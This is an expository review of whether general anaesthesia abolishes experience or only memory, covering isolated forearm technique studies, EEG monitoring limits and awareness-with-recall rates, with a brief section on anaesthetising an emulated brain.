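# Whether general anaesthesia abolishes experience or only memory, and what would anaesthetise an emulated brain

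## What general anaesthesia does and the two readings of it

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a person can go through surgery without moving and, usually, without remembering any of it. The word dates from 1846, when the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed it to describe the state of a patient who had inhaled ether and had an operation without apparent suffering. More than 160 years later, according to *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*, there was still no consensus on what single feature defines the state.

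Anaesthetists can see that a patient lies still, and they can ask her afterwards what she recalls. Usually she recalls nothing, which is equally consistent with having felt nothing and with having felt something but kept no memory of it. *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Teig, Hudetz and Mashour, 2012) begins with a nervous woman in the holding area who asks how the anaesthetist will know that she is unconscious. Philosophers can ask a version of her question about a brain running as software, namely which change to the program would make it unconscious.

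### Several goals, several drugs

A common definition of general anaesthesia has four parts: unconsciousness, amnesia, immobility and antinociception (blocking the nerve signals that tissue damage sets off). *Perioperative Multimodal General Anesthesia Focusing on Specific CNS Targets* gives this list and matches drugs to it. Opioids provide antinociception, injected propofol starts unconsciousness, an inhaled ether sustains it and produces amnesia, and a muscle relaxant keeps the patient still. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013), in *Psychology in the operating theatre*, list only three aims (analgesia, unconsciousness and muscle paralysis) and leave out amnesia. The difference matters because if the drugs reliably stopped experience, there would be nothing to forget, and amnesia would only be a precaution.

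Ether once did all of these jobs alone. Anaesthetists moved to combinations of drugs, or "balanced" anaesthesia, to avoid relying on ether. *Multimodal General Anesthesia* (Brown, Pavone and Naranjo, 2018) explains that a combination uses less of each drug than if that drug were given alone, which makes the wanted effects more likely and side effects less likely.

The drawback is that one component can fail while another works. Wang and colleagues point out that a patient who receives enough relaxant to paralyse her but too little of the drug meant to make her unconscious will lie there awake. The right dose also changes during the operation, because a deep incision rouses the brain more than a superficial one does. Minimum alveolar concentration, the classic measure of an inhaled anaesthetic's strength, is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon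 cuts the skin. It measures immobility, so it can't show whether a patient is unconscious.

| Drug or family | Main target | Usual job |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | GABA-A receptors | Starts anaesthesia; as an infusion, maintains it |
| Etomidate | GABA-A receptors | Starts anaesthesia |
| Sevoflurane and other inhaled ethers | Mainly GABA-A receptors, plus several others | Maintain anaesthesia |
| Benzodiazepines, such as midazolam | GABA-A receptors, at a separate binding site | Calm the patient; cause amnesia |
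| Ketamine | NMDA receptors | Relieves pain at low doses; anaesthetises at higher ones |
| Xenon | NMDA receptors | Inhaled anaesthetic, seldom in use |
| Dexmedetomidine | Alpha-2 adrenergic receptors | Sedates in a way that resembles sleep |
| Opioids, such as fentanyl | Opioid receptors | Blunt the response to tissue damage |
| Neuromuscular blockers | Acetylcholine receptors on muscle | Paralyse |

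GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Its GABA-A receptor is a channel that lets chloride into the neuron, making it harder to fire. In the mouse thalamus, propofol at concentrations like those in patients made these inhibitory currents larger and longer, and relay cells fired less in response to incoming signals, according to Kordas's (2026) review, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*.

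Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, but it does not simply quieten the brain. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) describes an influential model in which low concentrations of the drug act first on inhibitory cells, and the cortex becomes more excitable. The paper gives approximate intravenous doses of 0.1 to 0.5 mg/kg for pain relief, 0.5 to 1 mg/kg for a feeling of detachment from body and surroundings, and 1 to 2 mg/kg for unresponsiveness. Xenon blocks the same receptor but slows the brain's electrical rhythms much as conventional anaesthetics do. Knowing which receptor a drug blocks is therefore not enough to predict the state it produces, and a finding about one anaesthetic can't simply be applied to another.

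Neuromuscular blockers paralyse the muscles but, as Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008) stress in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, do not affect consciousness.

### Sedation, surgical anaesthesia and the monitor

Sedation and general anaesthesia lie on one continuum, and clinicians define its stages by what the patient responds to. In the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Continuum of Depth of Sedation* (1999), minimally sedated patients respond normally to speech. Under moderate sedation they still respond purposefully to a voice or a touch, and under deep sedation only to repeated or painful stimulation. Under general anaesthesia, even a painful stimulus does not rouse them. The society warns of a significant risk that patients under deep sedation will slip into general anaesthesia.

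All of these stages describe behaviour. Alkire and colleagues note that low sedative doses bring on something like drunkenness, with amnesia and a distorted sense of time, and that at slightly higher doses the patient stops moving on command and clinicians consider her unconscious. Clinicians here use "unconscious" to mean unresponsive, while consciousness researchers use it to mean having no experience at all, and mixing up the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

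Volunteer experiments may also be a poor guide to surgical anaesthesia. Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, observe that most of what researchers know about these drugs and the brain comes from studies of a single agent, mostly while the drug was taking effect or during steady sedation. Surgical patients receive several drugs together and are also exposed to the stimulus of surgery. The Finnish study *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* states that unresponsiveness in experiments of its kind corresponds to moderate sedation and is not comparable with surgical anaesthesia.

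Besides observing behaviour, anaesthetists use the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In an alert person the trace is fast and low in voltage. As the dose of most anaesthetics rises, the trace changes to large slow waves like those of deep sleep, then to burst suppression, in which brief bursts of activity interrupt a nearly flat line, and at the extreme to a completely flat line.

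Few anaesthetists read the raw EEG throughout an operation. Many use a processed index, most often the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from forehead electrodes. BIS runs from 100 in an alert person down to 0 for a flat EEG, and anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Wang and colleagues describe it as a statistical guide, since most patients at a given reading will be unconscious but a particular patient may be an outlier. Bonhomme and colleagues judge that the index is not sensitive or specific enough to distinguish a patient with no experience from one who is dreaming or one who hears the surgeon.

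Ketamine adds to the problem because it produces fast EEG rhythms that raise BIS. When an anaesthetist adds it to sevoflurane, BIS can rise while the anaesthetic effect deepens, and Chauhan and Khan warn that anyone who doses by BIS may then give too much sevoflurane. Among the other components of anaesthesia, muscle block has mature monitoring instruments, while those for amnesia and analgesia are still under development, according to *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram*.

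### How a patient comes to have nothing to report

Most researchers now use the vocabulary from *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness* (Sanders, Tononi and colleagues, 2012). A person has experience, or consciousness, if they feel, see, hear or think anything at all. Connectedness is experience of the outside world, including the surgery. Responsiveness is purposeful behaviour in reaction to a command or stimulus. A dreamer has experience without connectedness, and a patient who is awake but paralysed has both without responsiveness.

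These distinctions yield three possible states for a person who does not respond. She may be in connected consciousness, hearing voices or feeling the operation. She may be in disconnected consciousness, with a dream or some stranger inner experience running while the outside world is shut out. Or she may have no experience, which Bonhomme and colleagues expect to be the most common of the three under general anaesthesia. (Some papers, *Foundations of Human Consciousness* among them, count the absence of experience as a disconnected state too, so "disconnected" on its own does not reveal whether anyone was dreaming.)

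A patient who has an experience must still form a memory of it, keep that memory, retrieve it and report it. If any of these steps fails, the anaesthetist may not learn that she had the experience.

| What fails | What went on in the operating theatre | Why there is no account of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The patient felt nothing | There was nothing to remember |
| Connectedness | She dreamt, or had some other inner experience | The surgery never entered it, and the dream may fade as well |
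| Responsiveness | She heard or felt the surgery but could not signal | Nobody learns of it at the time; everything then hangs on memory |
| Memory | She heard or felt the surgery and might even have answered | No lasting trace formed, or she cannot retrieve it |
| Report | She heard or felt the surgery and remembers it | Nobody asked, or asked too early, or she kept it to herself |

Patients' failure to report memories of surgery is a real problem. Wang and colleagues describe memories that surface only after more vivid memories of the hospital stay have faded, which is why the better studies interview patients several times. They also describe people who remember surgery but never complain, some because they now avoid doctors.

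For this reason Kordas calls the postoperative report a compound outcome. The evidence is also lopsided, because a patient who accurately repeats what the surgeon said has shown that she took in, stored and retrieved the words, while one who repeats nothing has not shown which step failed. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* that this imbalance arises because a person can notice that she is having an experience but nobody can experience having none, so every claim of absence is an inference. Positive reports can also be unreliable, since people who have just woken sometimes confabulate.

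### Tissue damage and felt pain

The distinction between processing and experience also applies to pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and transmission of signals about damage to the body. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" (quoted in Graff and Grosh, 2018, *Multimodal Analgesia and Alternatives to Opioids for Postoperative Analgesia*). Nociception can occur in someone who feels nothing, and much of it continues under anaesthesia. Bonhomme and colleagues cite a finding that noxious stimulation still activated the spinal cord and cortex under propofol, although the drug had rearranged the cortical networks that handle such signals. An arm may pull away from a noxious stimulus by reflex alone.

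When *Machines, mathematics, and modules* refers to "potential ongoing pain" in an unmoving and unconscious patient, the phrase has to mean ongoing nociception, unless the patient is in fact conscious. Bodily signs don't show which is the case. Many anaesthetists learn to look for wakefulness in a paralysed patient's heart rate, blood pressure, tears and sweat, but Wang and colleagues say the evidence is against this practice. If a patient's pulse stays level after the incision, opioids may have blunted her nociception while leaving her experience intact.

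### Abolition or amnesia

The abolition hypothesis is that adequate general anaesthesia stops experience. The amnesia hypothesis is that experience continues under anaesthesia and the drugs prevent only its later recall. Both predict that the patient will report no experience when she wakes. They make different predictions about tests done during the operation, such as leaving one hand free of the paralysing drug to see whether she responds, or measuring what her brain can still do.

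Both views have some support. In favour of the view that anaesthesia abolishes experience, Alkire and colleagues argue that consciousness must vanish at some dose between the one that stops a patient responding and the one that flattens the EEG. This seems hard to dispute, but the interval is wide, and surgery takes place within it. In favour of the view that anaesthesia abolishes only memory, patients given midazolam for an endoscopy may be awake and talking throughout, yet many later believe they were unconscious. This proves that a drug can lead people to report sincerely but wrongly that they were unconscious. However, the evidence concerns one drug at a sedative dose, and falls well short of showing that sevoflurane works the same way during abdominal surgery.

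According to the research summary in *Capturing Pain in the Cortex during General Anesthesia*, inhaled and intravenous anaesthetics can block memory at considerably lower doses than those that take away consciousness and movement. If that is right, a patient who is gradually anaesthetised passes through a range of doses in which the amnesia hypothesis is true of her, because she is still experiencing things but will remember none of them. It is still disputed whether the doses used in surgery are above that range, and whether they stay above it until the operation ends.

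If an anaesthetic counts as adequate only when it has stopped all experience, the abolition hypothesis is true by definition. A meaningful test of the hypothesis needs a standard of adequacy that does not mention experience, such as a drug concentration, a BIS range or the absence of movement in a patient who is free to move.

The two hypotheses need not be the only possibilities. The answer may differ by drug, because ketamine's effects are very different from propofol's, and dose will matter for any drug. The answer may also change during a procedure, because putting a tube into the windpipe is a far stronger stimulus than the quiet minutes before it. Patients differ too. In a propofol study that Kordas reviews, some people stopped responding while others with similar amounts of the drug in their blood did not. Those who stopped had shown weaker networks in the EEG's alpha rhythm before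 they received any propofol.

Disconnected consciousness does not fit either hypothesis well. A patient who dreams of a beach during surgery is still having experiences, but she has no experience of the surgery to forget. Sanders and colleagues would count her anaesthetic a success, since they see preventing the experience of surgery as a key goal, whether by ending consciousness or by cutting it off from the environment. Patients may or may not agree. Bonhomme and colleagues report that people give varied answers when asked which states they would accept under anaesthesia, and that the prospect of feeling pain or remembering the operation strongly influences their answers.

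### The same question for an emulated brain

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's causal organisation, meaning its neurons, their connections and how each affects the others, in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether it would have experiences. Suppose it would. It would have no bloodstream to carry propofol, but it would have numerical settings that represent what propofol alters, such as how long an inhibitory current lasts after each signal. A parameter-level anaesthetic would be a reversible change to such settings, meant to stop experience. An operator could also make separate edits to disconnect the emulation's outputs, cut off its inputs or prevent it from storing memories, each far more selectively than any drug can in a patient. After any of these edits, the emulation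 might report remembering nothing of the procedure, but the operator would still have to find out whether it had felt anything.

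## The isolated forearm technique

The isolated forearm technique keeps the neuromuscular blocker out of one arm, so a patient who wakes during the operation can answer questions with her hand. Her answers don't depend on remembering the operation later, so they bear directly on the amnesia hypothesis. The anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the technique in 1977 to look for wakefulness in women having Caesarean sections.

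### Cuff, command and squeeze

*ConsCIOUS2*, the University of Auckland's protocol for one arm of an international study of young adults, describes the steps. The researchers first check that the patient can follow the commands while awake. In the operating theatre, she has a drip in one arm and a blood-pressure cuff around the other forearm. The anaesthetist injects the drug meant to make her unconscious, then inflates the cuff to 50 mmHg above her systolic pressure (the peak pressure in the arteries) before giving any blocker. Because blood can't pass the cuff, the blocker paralyses the rest of her body but not her hand.

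Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher addresses the patient by name and asks her to squeeze his hand. He begins a longer series of commands within ten seconds of the tube passing her vocal cords. One typical command is "if you have pain, squeeze my hand two times". The series takes less than two minutes, and the team then uses a nerve monitor to confirm that the blocker has not reached the hand. If the hand is within reach, they repeat the first commands when the surgeon cuts the skin and every 30 minutes after that.

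The cuff comes down after 20 minutes. According to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025), it need not stay up for the whole operation, because the blocker soon binds to the muscles and the rest clears from the blood. The cuff has to go up again before the anaesthetist gives another dose.

*Isolated forearm technique*, a meta-analysis by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) of studies since Tunstall's, counted a patient as responding if she moved when told to, or if she moved unprompted in a way that showed she wanted to communicate. It didn't count random jerks or reflexes. When a patient responds, the anaesthetist will normally deepen the anaesthetic. *Making brain monitoring routine*, which argues for EEG monitoring, notes that no hospital uses the technique routinely, so what is known about it comes from research.

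### How often patients respond

The most useful figures for ordinary practice come from two cohort studies that had several researchers in common. The first, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017), tested 260 adults at six sites straight after intubation, under whatever anaesthetic they would have received anyway. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned afterwards recalled anything of the operation.

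Half of these responders showed signs of sympathetic activation, the stress response that raises the pulse and blood pressure, compared with 2.4% of the other patients. These signs are therefore somewhat informative, but an anaesthetist who relied on them would have missed half of the patients who squeezed a researcher's hand.

Responders were also younger than non-responders (39 on average, against 51), and among patients under 40 the response rate was 11%. The team therefore ran a second study, *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022), which tested 338 people aged 18 to 40. Of these, 37 responded, again 11%. Women responded more often than men (31 of 232 against 6 of 106). The University of Sydney's press statement, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), says women were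 three times as likely to respond, but this treats an adjusted odds ratio of 2.7 as a ratio of risks. The raw rates differ by a factor of about 2.4. ScienceAlert's *Some people are still conscious under anaesthesia* quotes the researchers as writing that any differences in dosing were small and do not explain the gap between women and men.

Nearly half of the 37 responders indicated pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one of the 338 patients clearly recalled the surgery.

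Both studies suggest that anaesthesia can be too light around intubation. An anaesthetist may start with a single injection, which begins to wear off within minutes, and then insert a tube into the windpipe before an inhaled drug has built up. In the young adults, continuous anaesthesia between the first injection and intubation was associated with less than half the odds of a response (odds ratio 0.43). In the 2017 study, among patients who were not receiving all their anaesthetic by vein, an inhaled anaesthetic before intubation was associated with about 80% lower odds. Neither study assigned these treatments at random, but the pharmacology makes a causal explanation plausible.

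Rates were far higher in older studies. A 2012 review by Sanders and colleagues put the median at 37%. Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies and counted 393 responders among 1,131 patients, or 35%. That pool includes the 2017 cohort, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the patients but only 12 of the responders. Without it, the rate is 44% among 871 patients.

The individual results are scattered so widely that no average describes them well:

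| Patients and anaesthetic | When the researchers gave commands | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in routine practice, mixed drugs (2017 cohort) | After intubation | 12 of 260 (5%) |
| Ages 18 to 40 in routine practice, mixed drugs (Lennertz and colleagues) | After intubation | 37 of 338 (11%) |
| Caesarean sections, eight studies, mixed drugs | Varied | 202 of 385 (52%) |
| Gynaecological surgery, isoflurane, BIS target 55 to 60 | Induction and surgery | 11 of 34 (32%) |
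| Gynaecological surgery, propofol infusion, BIS target 55 to 60 | Induction and surgery | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| Gynaecological surgery, midazolam and alfentanil | Induction and surgery | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Gynaecological surgery, injected and inhaled drugs together | Induction and surgery | 0 of 68 |

(All but the second row come from the studies in Linassi and colleagues; the Caesarean total is a sum over their table.)

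Over half of the responders in the meta-analysis were having Caesarean sections, for which anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low for the baby's sake. The four gynaecological rows come from studies by Ian Russell, who has probably done more forearm studies than anyone. He did one of the four with the psychologist Michael Wang. In the isoflurane study, his patients received around 0.3 of the minimum alveolar concentration, towards the low end of clinical practice. He described midazolam with alfentanil as "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia. Russell gave commands during surgery as well as at the start, which gave patients more chances to respond.

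The meta-analysis does not clearly show that light dosing explains the high response rates. Two anaesthetists who did not know the results classed 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light. Under those regimens 141 of 325 patients responded (43%), compared with 240 of 546 (44%) under the others, excluding the 2017 cohort. Linassi and colleagues likewise found only a trend that was not statistically significant. The ratings may be wrong, since the anaesthetists worked from drugs and doses on paper and rated Russell's isoflurane regimen as adequate. Either way, nobody should assume that a standard regimen rules out a response.

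Some of the other comparisons in the meta-analysis are weak evidence. During surgery itself, patients on inhaled anaesthetics responded less often than patients on intravenous ones (18% against 48%), and patients whose anaesthetist used a brain monitor to guide the dose responded more often than the rest (57% against 19%). These percentages come from a model that weights the studies. The second comparison doesn't show that monitoring itself makes patients more likely to respond, because three of the four monitor-guided regimens aimed for a BIS between 55 and 70, at or above the top of the usual range. Only seven of the 22 studies were randomised, most were of low quality, and within these groups differences between studies accounted for roughly 77 to 89% of the variation in rates.

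For a healthy adult in a modern hospital, a response rate of 5 to 11% just after intubation is a much better guide than 35%. The rate in the middle of a routine operation is less certain, because the high figures for that phase come mostly from small studies with unusual regimens.

### EEG and BIS readings in responders

The EEG cannot reliably identify responders, so the cuff is still needed. In the 2017 cohort, EEG monitor readings after intubation averaged 52 in responders and 43 in everyone else, but the standard deviation was 16 in both groups, so the readings overlapped heavily. The responders' average was also in the middle of the range that anaesthetists aim for.

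Russell's results are similar. When his patients responded, the median BIS was 60 under isoflurane and 61 under propofol, and a quarter of the isoflurane readings were 50 or below. In an earlier study he used a different EEG monitor, the Narcotrend, to guide intravenous anaesthesia, and all 12 patients responded.

Part of the problem is that paralysis itself lowers BIS. Linassi and colleagues and Pandit both cite an experiment in which awake volunteers received a neuromuscular blocker and no anaesthetic, and their BIS fell as low as 44. The fast activity a forehead electrode picks up comes partly from muscle, so the monitor computes a lower number when the muscles go slack, even if the person is awake.

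Patients can respond during anaesthesia while their raw EEG shows strong slow delta waves together with an alpha rhythm over the forehead, a pattern many researchers take as a sign of unconsciousness. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) reported this in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, using frontal recordings from 90 of the patients in the international forearm study. They had decided beforehand that a single responder with the pattern would refute that interpretation. Six of the 90 had responded, and three of the six showed the pattern as they did so, immediately after intubation, with frequency spectra similar to those of non-responders at the same hospitals. The other three, who lacked the pattern, responded later and had received ketamine and less inhaled anaesthetic. None of the depth-of-anaesthesia indices the team derived reliably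 distinguished responders from non-responders.

*Using EEG markers to make inferences about anaesthetic-induced altered states of arousal*, by Brown, Purdon and colleagues, criticised the earlier paper as a secondary analysis of a heterogeneous database from several centres. This is a fair criticism of the failure to find a good index, because six responders on different drugs give little statistical power to find one. It weakens the three counterexamples much less. If the squeezes were real and the recordings sound, the pattern can occur in someone who is following instructions, however mixed the rest of the data.

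Researchers are still looking for an EEG marker. ANZCA, the Australian and New Zealand college of anaesthetists, has a project under Robert Sanders to test whether permutation entropy, a measure of how irregular the signal is, separates responders from non-responders in the young-adult study when only high frequencies are analysed. Others have used machine learning. *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* uses data from a trial of 40 patients in which an investigator asked for a hand squeeze every 30 seconds and counted patients as conscious for as long as they complied. An index trained on these data can at best predict squeezes, because the data don't show whether a patient who has stopped squeezing still has any experience.

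Brain imaging has the same limitation, as well as a problem with dose. For a 2024 conference poster, *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues scanned 25 volunteers on propofol and the opioid remifentanil. The team raised the propofol until the volunteers stopped responding, at about 5.4 micrograms per millilitre on average, then lowered it to about 1.9, applied a painful stimulus and asked questions. Ten responded. In those ten, the thalamus had stronger links with the default mode network, a group of cortical regions most active when a person is not focused on an outside task, and weaker links with the executive control network. But the team adjusted the dose for each volunteer, so the responders may simply have had less propofol in their brains.

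### From a squeeze to an experience

A patient might squeeze a hand on request automatically, without consciously hearing the request. Nilsen and colleagues note that some researchers doubt that complex behaviour always comes with experience, citing sleepwalking and blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex react correctly to things they deny seeing. A hand squeeze is much simpler than sleepwalking, and these patients had rehearsed it that morning.

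As a partial check, Lennertz and colleagues had the researchers also speak a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the meaning of the words made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The meaning therefore probably mattered, but the evidence is weak, and the four patients who squeezed only after the nonsense suggest that some squeezes are reactions to hearing a voice rather than responses to the command.

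Answers to the pain question are harder to dismiss as a grasp reflex. To answer, a patient has to understand a conditional sentence, check how she feels, remember that two squeezes mean pain, and squeeze twice if she feels it. Some responders gave the signal and some did not, as one would expect if they were reporting on themselves. Even so, a confused patient might squeeze twice because she has just heard the word "two", and a few questions with known answers would make the pain reports more convincing. Tunstall took this kind of questioning further than anyone. By Pandit's account, he once kept a paralysed patient largely awake and "conversed" with her through her hand for an entire operation, which no ethics committee would now allow. Her case shows how much a patient can communicate with one free hand, but she was under very little anaesthetic.

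Lennertz and colleagues call the state of their responders "a higher level of consciousness than patients (or their anesthesiologists) anticipate". This seems right for those who signalled pain. Denying that they felt anything would mean supposing that a person can understand a question about pain and answer yes without experiencing anything, and there is no independent evidence that this happens under anaesthesia. If they did feel pain, the amnesia hypothesis was true of them for at least those two minutes, since nobody in either cohort remembered the commands. A single squeeze is weaker evidence of experience, and this argument does not cover patients who never squeezed.

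### Dysanaesthesia and the missing protest

Responders almost never wave their free hand about, as a person who woke up in pain surely would. Pandit, citing a systematic review, says that they lie still until someone speaks to them and then move their fingers as told, and that only 11% show even jerky movements, which don't always coincide with anything painful.

Pandit calls this pattern "dysanaesthesia", a term he proposed in 2013 for a third state in which the patient is neither awake nor properly anaesthetised. She takes in enough to obey a command, but the surgery does not trouble her enough to make her act unprompted. If he is right, a response to a command is poor evidence that the patient is suffering, even when it clearly shows that she heard.

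There are more ordinary explanations. The patients had agreed beforehand to respond to commands, and Pandit himself notes that they did not expect to find themselves awake. The drugs may also stop people from acting on their own initiative before they stop them from following commands. MIT News' *Studying consciousness without affecting it* describes a test in which volunteers squeeze in time with their own breathing, unprompted. They stopped at lower estimated drug concentrations than volunteers in a separate study who had to respond to sounds. The comparison between studies is rough, but it fits a patient who can answer a question about pain yet doesn't think to raise the alarm. Her silence before the question would then be weak evidence of how much it hurt.

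Pandit's second oddity is that patients who receive no blocker often move during light anaesthesia, but apparently never on command. In his first trial, 100 people having urological surgery heard a command every two minutes. Twenty-four moved at some point during the operation, but none moved when told to. His second, *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025), gave the same result in patients with BIS monitoring. The two trials covered 300 patients, with anaesthetic at levels close to those in many forearm studies (BIS 50 to 60). Patients in forearm studies, who have only one arm free to move, show the opposite pattern, moving it on command but not spontaneously.

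Pandit's proposed explanation is that paralysis itself rouses the brain. Anaesthetists used to assume the opposite, reasoning that slack muscles send fewer signals to the brain. Pandit draws on the neuroanatomist Ray Guillery, who held that when a sensation arrives, older parts of the nervous system start a movement immediately and send the cortex the sensation along with a copy of the motor command, called the efference copy. The movement then produces further sensations, which the cortex compares with those the copy led it to expect. If they match, the cortex doesn't need to respond, but a mismatch rouses it because it has to work out what went wrong.

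Pandit applies this to light anaesthesia as follows. With no blocker, the scalpel triggers a command to jerk, the body jerks, and the cortex is not roused. With full paralysis, the command goes out but nothing moves. This mismatch rouses the cortex, repeated attempts rouse it further, and the patient may end up awake and terrified, which would help explain why most remembered awareness involves a blocker. With one arm free, the mismatch is nearly as large, so the patient is alert enough to understand speech. But when she squeezes on command, her hand moves as the brain intended, which keeps her from waking further. Epidural anaesthesia seems to fit too, since it blocks signals in both directions, leaving nothing to compare, and tends to make people drowsy.

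The account is ingenious, but Pandit acknowledges that it was fitted to facts already known and doesn't yet yield a testable prediction. He also accepts that the preparation of forearm patients could explain part of the difference, and that Guillery's view of consciousness is controversial.

Two further problems seem serious. The first is why a roused patient with a free hand doesn't use it before anyone speaks. Pandit answers that the commands come so often that there is hardly time. That may be true of some studies, but in the Auckland protocol the commands after intubation take under two minutes and the cuff stays up for twenty. The second is that the comparison between paralysed and unparalysed patients is uneven. In the two cohort studies, the commands came just after a tube had gone into the windpipe, whereas the unparalysed patients were breathing for themselves, typically through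 a device that sits above the vocal cords and is much less stimulating. A trial that matched the airway, the drug dose and the timing of the command, and varied only the blocker, would be far more informative. Bonhomme and colleagues point out that patients without a blocker need no cuff, so half of such a trial would be easy to run.

### When the hand stays still

Pandit thinks the technique's real clinical value is in showing when a patient does not respond. He argues that a patient who moves neither spontaneously nor in response to repeated commands is certainly anaesthetised well enough, however low the dose, and that no other monitor can provide that certainty.

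This is too strong, even for connected consciousness. The hand may be too weak to squeeze, or the researcher may miss a feeble movement, and Linassi and colleagues warn of false negatives when the cuff is on the non-dominant arm. Their table may include five false negatives from Russell and Wang's study, in which none of the 68 patients responded but five are listed as having explicit recall. Those five may well be a mistake in the table, since the study's title refers to an "absence of memory for intraoperative information".

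Researchers could try to catch such cases by looking for the attempt to move instead of the movement. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, paralysed a hand in each of four volunteers with rocuronium, recorded their EEG as they tried to move it, and tested whether a computer could recognise the attempts. All four were awake, however, and attempted movement may produce a different EEG signal under anaesthesia.

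A patient may also hear the voice but not understand the sentence, or understand it and not bother to squeeze. If patients can stop acting on their own initiative while still obeying commands, they can presumably stop obeying while still hearing. Each command also tests only a few seconds, so a patient who did not respond after intubation might have responded at the incision, but in many of these studies nobody gave a command then.

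The test's main limitation is that it cannot detect disconnected consciousness, because a patient who is dreaming doesn't hear the command. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers interviewed volunteers, who had no surgery, about the period when they had been unresponsive. Four of 11 on propofol reported experiences unrelated to their surroundings, as did 5 of 11 on sevoflurane and 15 of 18 on dexmedetomidine. None of them reported awareness of the outside world.

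## Awareness that patients remember afterwards

Awareness with recall is experience during intended general anaesthesia that the patient remembers afterwards. Outside forearm studies, anaesthetists are unlikely to learn about any other kind of awareness. Published rates range from about 1 in 600 operations to about 1 in 20,000, and most of the difference seems to come from how the investigators asked about awareness.

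### The Brice interview

Most studies use a short structured interview that Brice, Hetherington and Utting published in 1970. The interviewer asks what the patient last remembers before going to sleep, what she first remembers after waking, whether she dreamt, and what the worst part of the operation was. The central question, in the wording of *Effectiveness and safety of ciprofol for the induction and maintenance*, is "Do you remember anything between going to sleep and waking up?"

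To catch memories that surface late, investigators may interview patients up to three times over as long as a month. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, describe a study by Sandin and colleagues in which six patients first reported awareness in the recovery room, seven one to three days after surgery, and five only after one to two weeks. A single early interview would have missed two thirds of them. At first, the memory of waking after the operation may mask the memory of awareness during it, because waking afterwards makes more sense to the patient. *Design and methodology of SNAP-1* describes a British survey that had only one interview and planned to scale up its count using studies that had three.

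When a patient answers yes, investigators check her account against the anaesthetic record before counting it as a case, because many people misunderstand what kind of anaesthetic they had. Mashour and colleagues found that patients who had not received general anaesthesia reported being aware under it as often as patients who had.

### Interview rates and the national audit

Interview studies have consistently found one or two cases of awareness per 1,000 general anaesthetics. The UK's Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5, 2014) instead collected reports that patients had volunteered to staff, and compared the total with an estimated 2.8 million general anaesthetics a year. An expert panel classed 141 of the 300 reports as certain, probable or possible awareness under general anaesthesia, a rate of 1 in 19,600 according to Cook and Pandit in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*.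 The often-quoted 1 in 19,000 comes from a slightly wider set of 147 cases, including some in intensive care. Even if all 471 initial approaches to the project had been genuine, the rate would have been only about 1 in 6,000.

The gap between the two methods varies widely between groups of patients. In the table below, the audit figures come from Cook and Pandit. The interview figures by blocker use come from a study of 11,785 patients in Sandhu and Dash's *Awareness During Anaesthesia* (2009). The interview figures for cardiac surgery come from Guo, Cheng and Yi's *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (2026), those for children from Wang and colleagues, and those for Caesareans from Odor, Bampoe and colleagues (2021).

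| Patients | Volunteered reports (NAP5) | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| All, or routine surgery | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 500 to 1,000 |
| With a neuromuscular blocker | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 560 |
| Without a blocker | 1 in 135,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cardiac surgery (NAP5: heart and chest) | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 67 to 250 |
| Children | 1 in 61,100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Caesarean section | 1 in 670 | 1 in 212 |

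In the audit, awareness was about 17 times as common with a blocker as without, and Pandit concludes that it is virtually confined to patients who receive one. The interview study suggests otherwise, since awareness there was less than twice as common with a blocker. Its rate without a blocker is imprecise because it rests on only about four patients. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that unparalysed patients also become aware but seldom mention it, perhaps because it frightens them less. The audit's paralysed group also included up to 20 cases of drug error, many of them syringe swaps that paralysed someone who was not yet anaesthetised, but excluding these would change the group's rate only to about 1 in 9,400.

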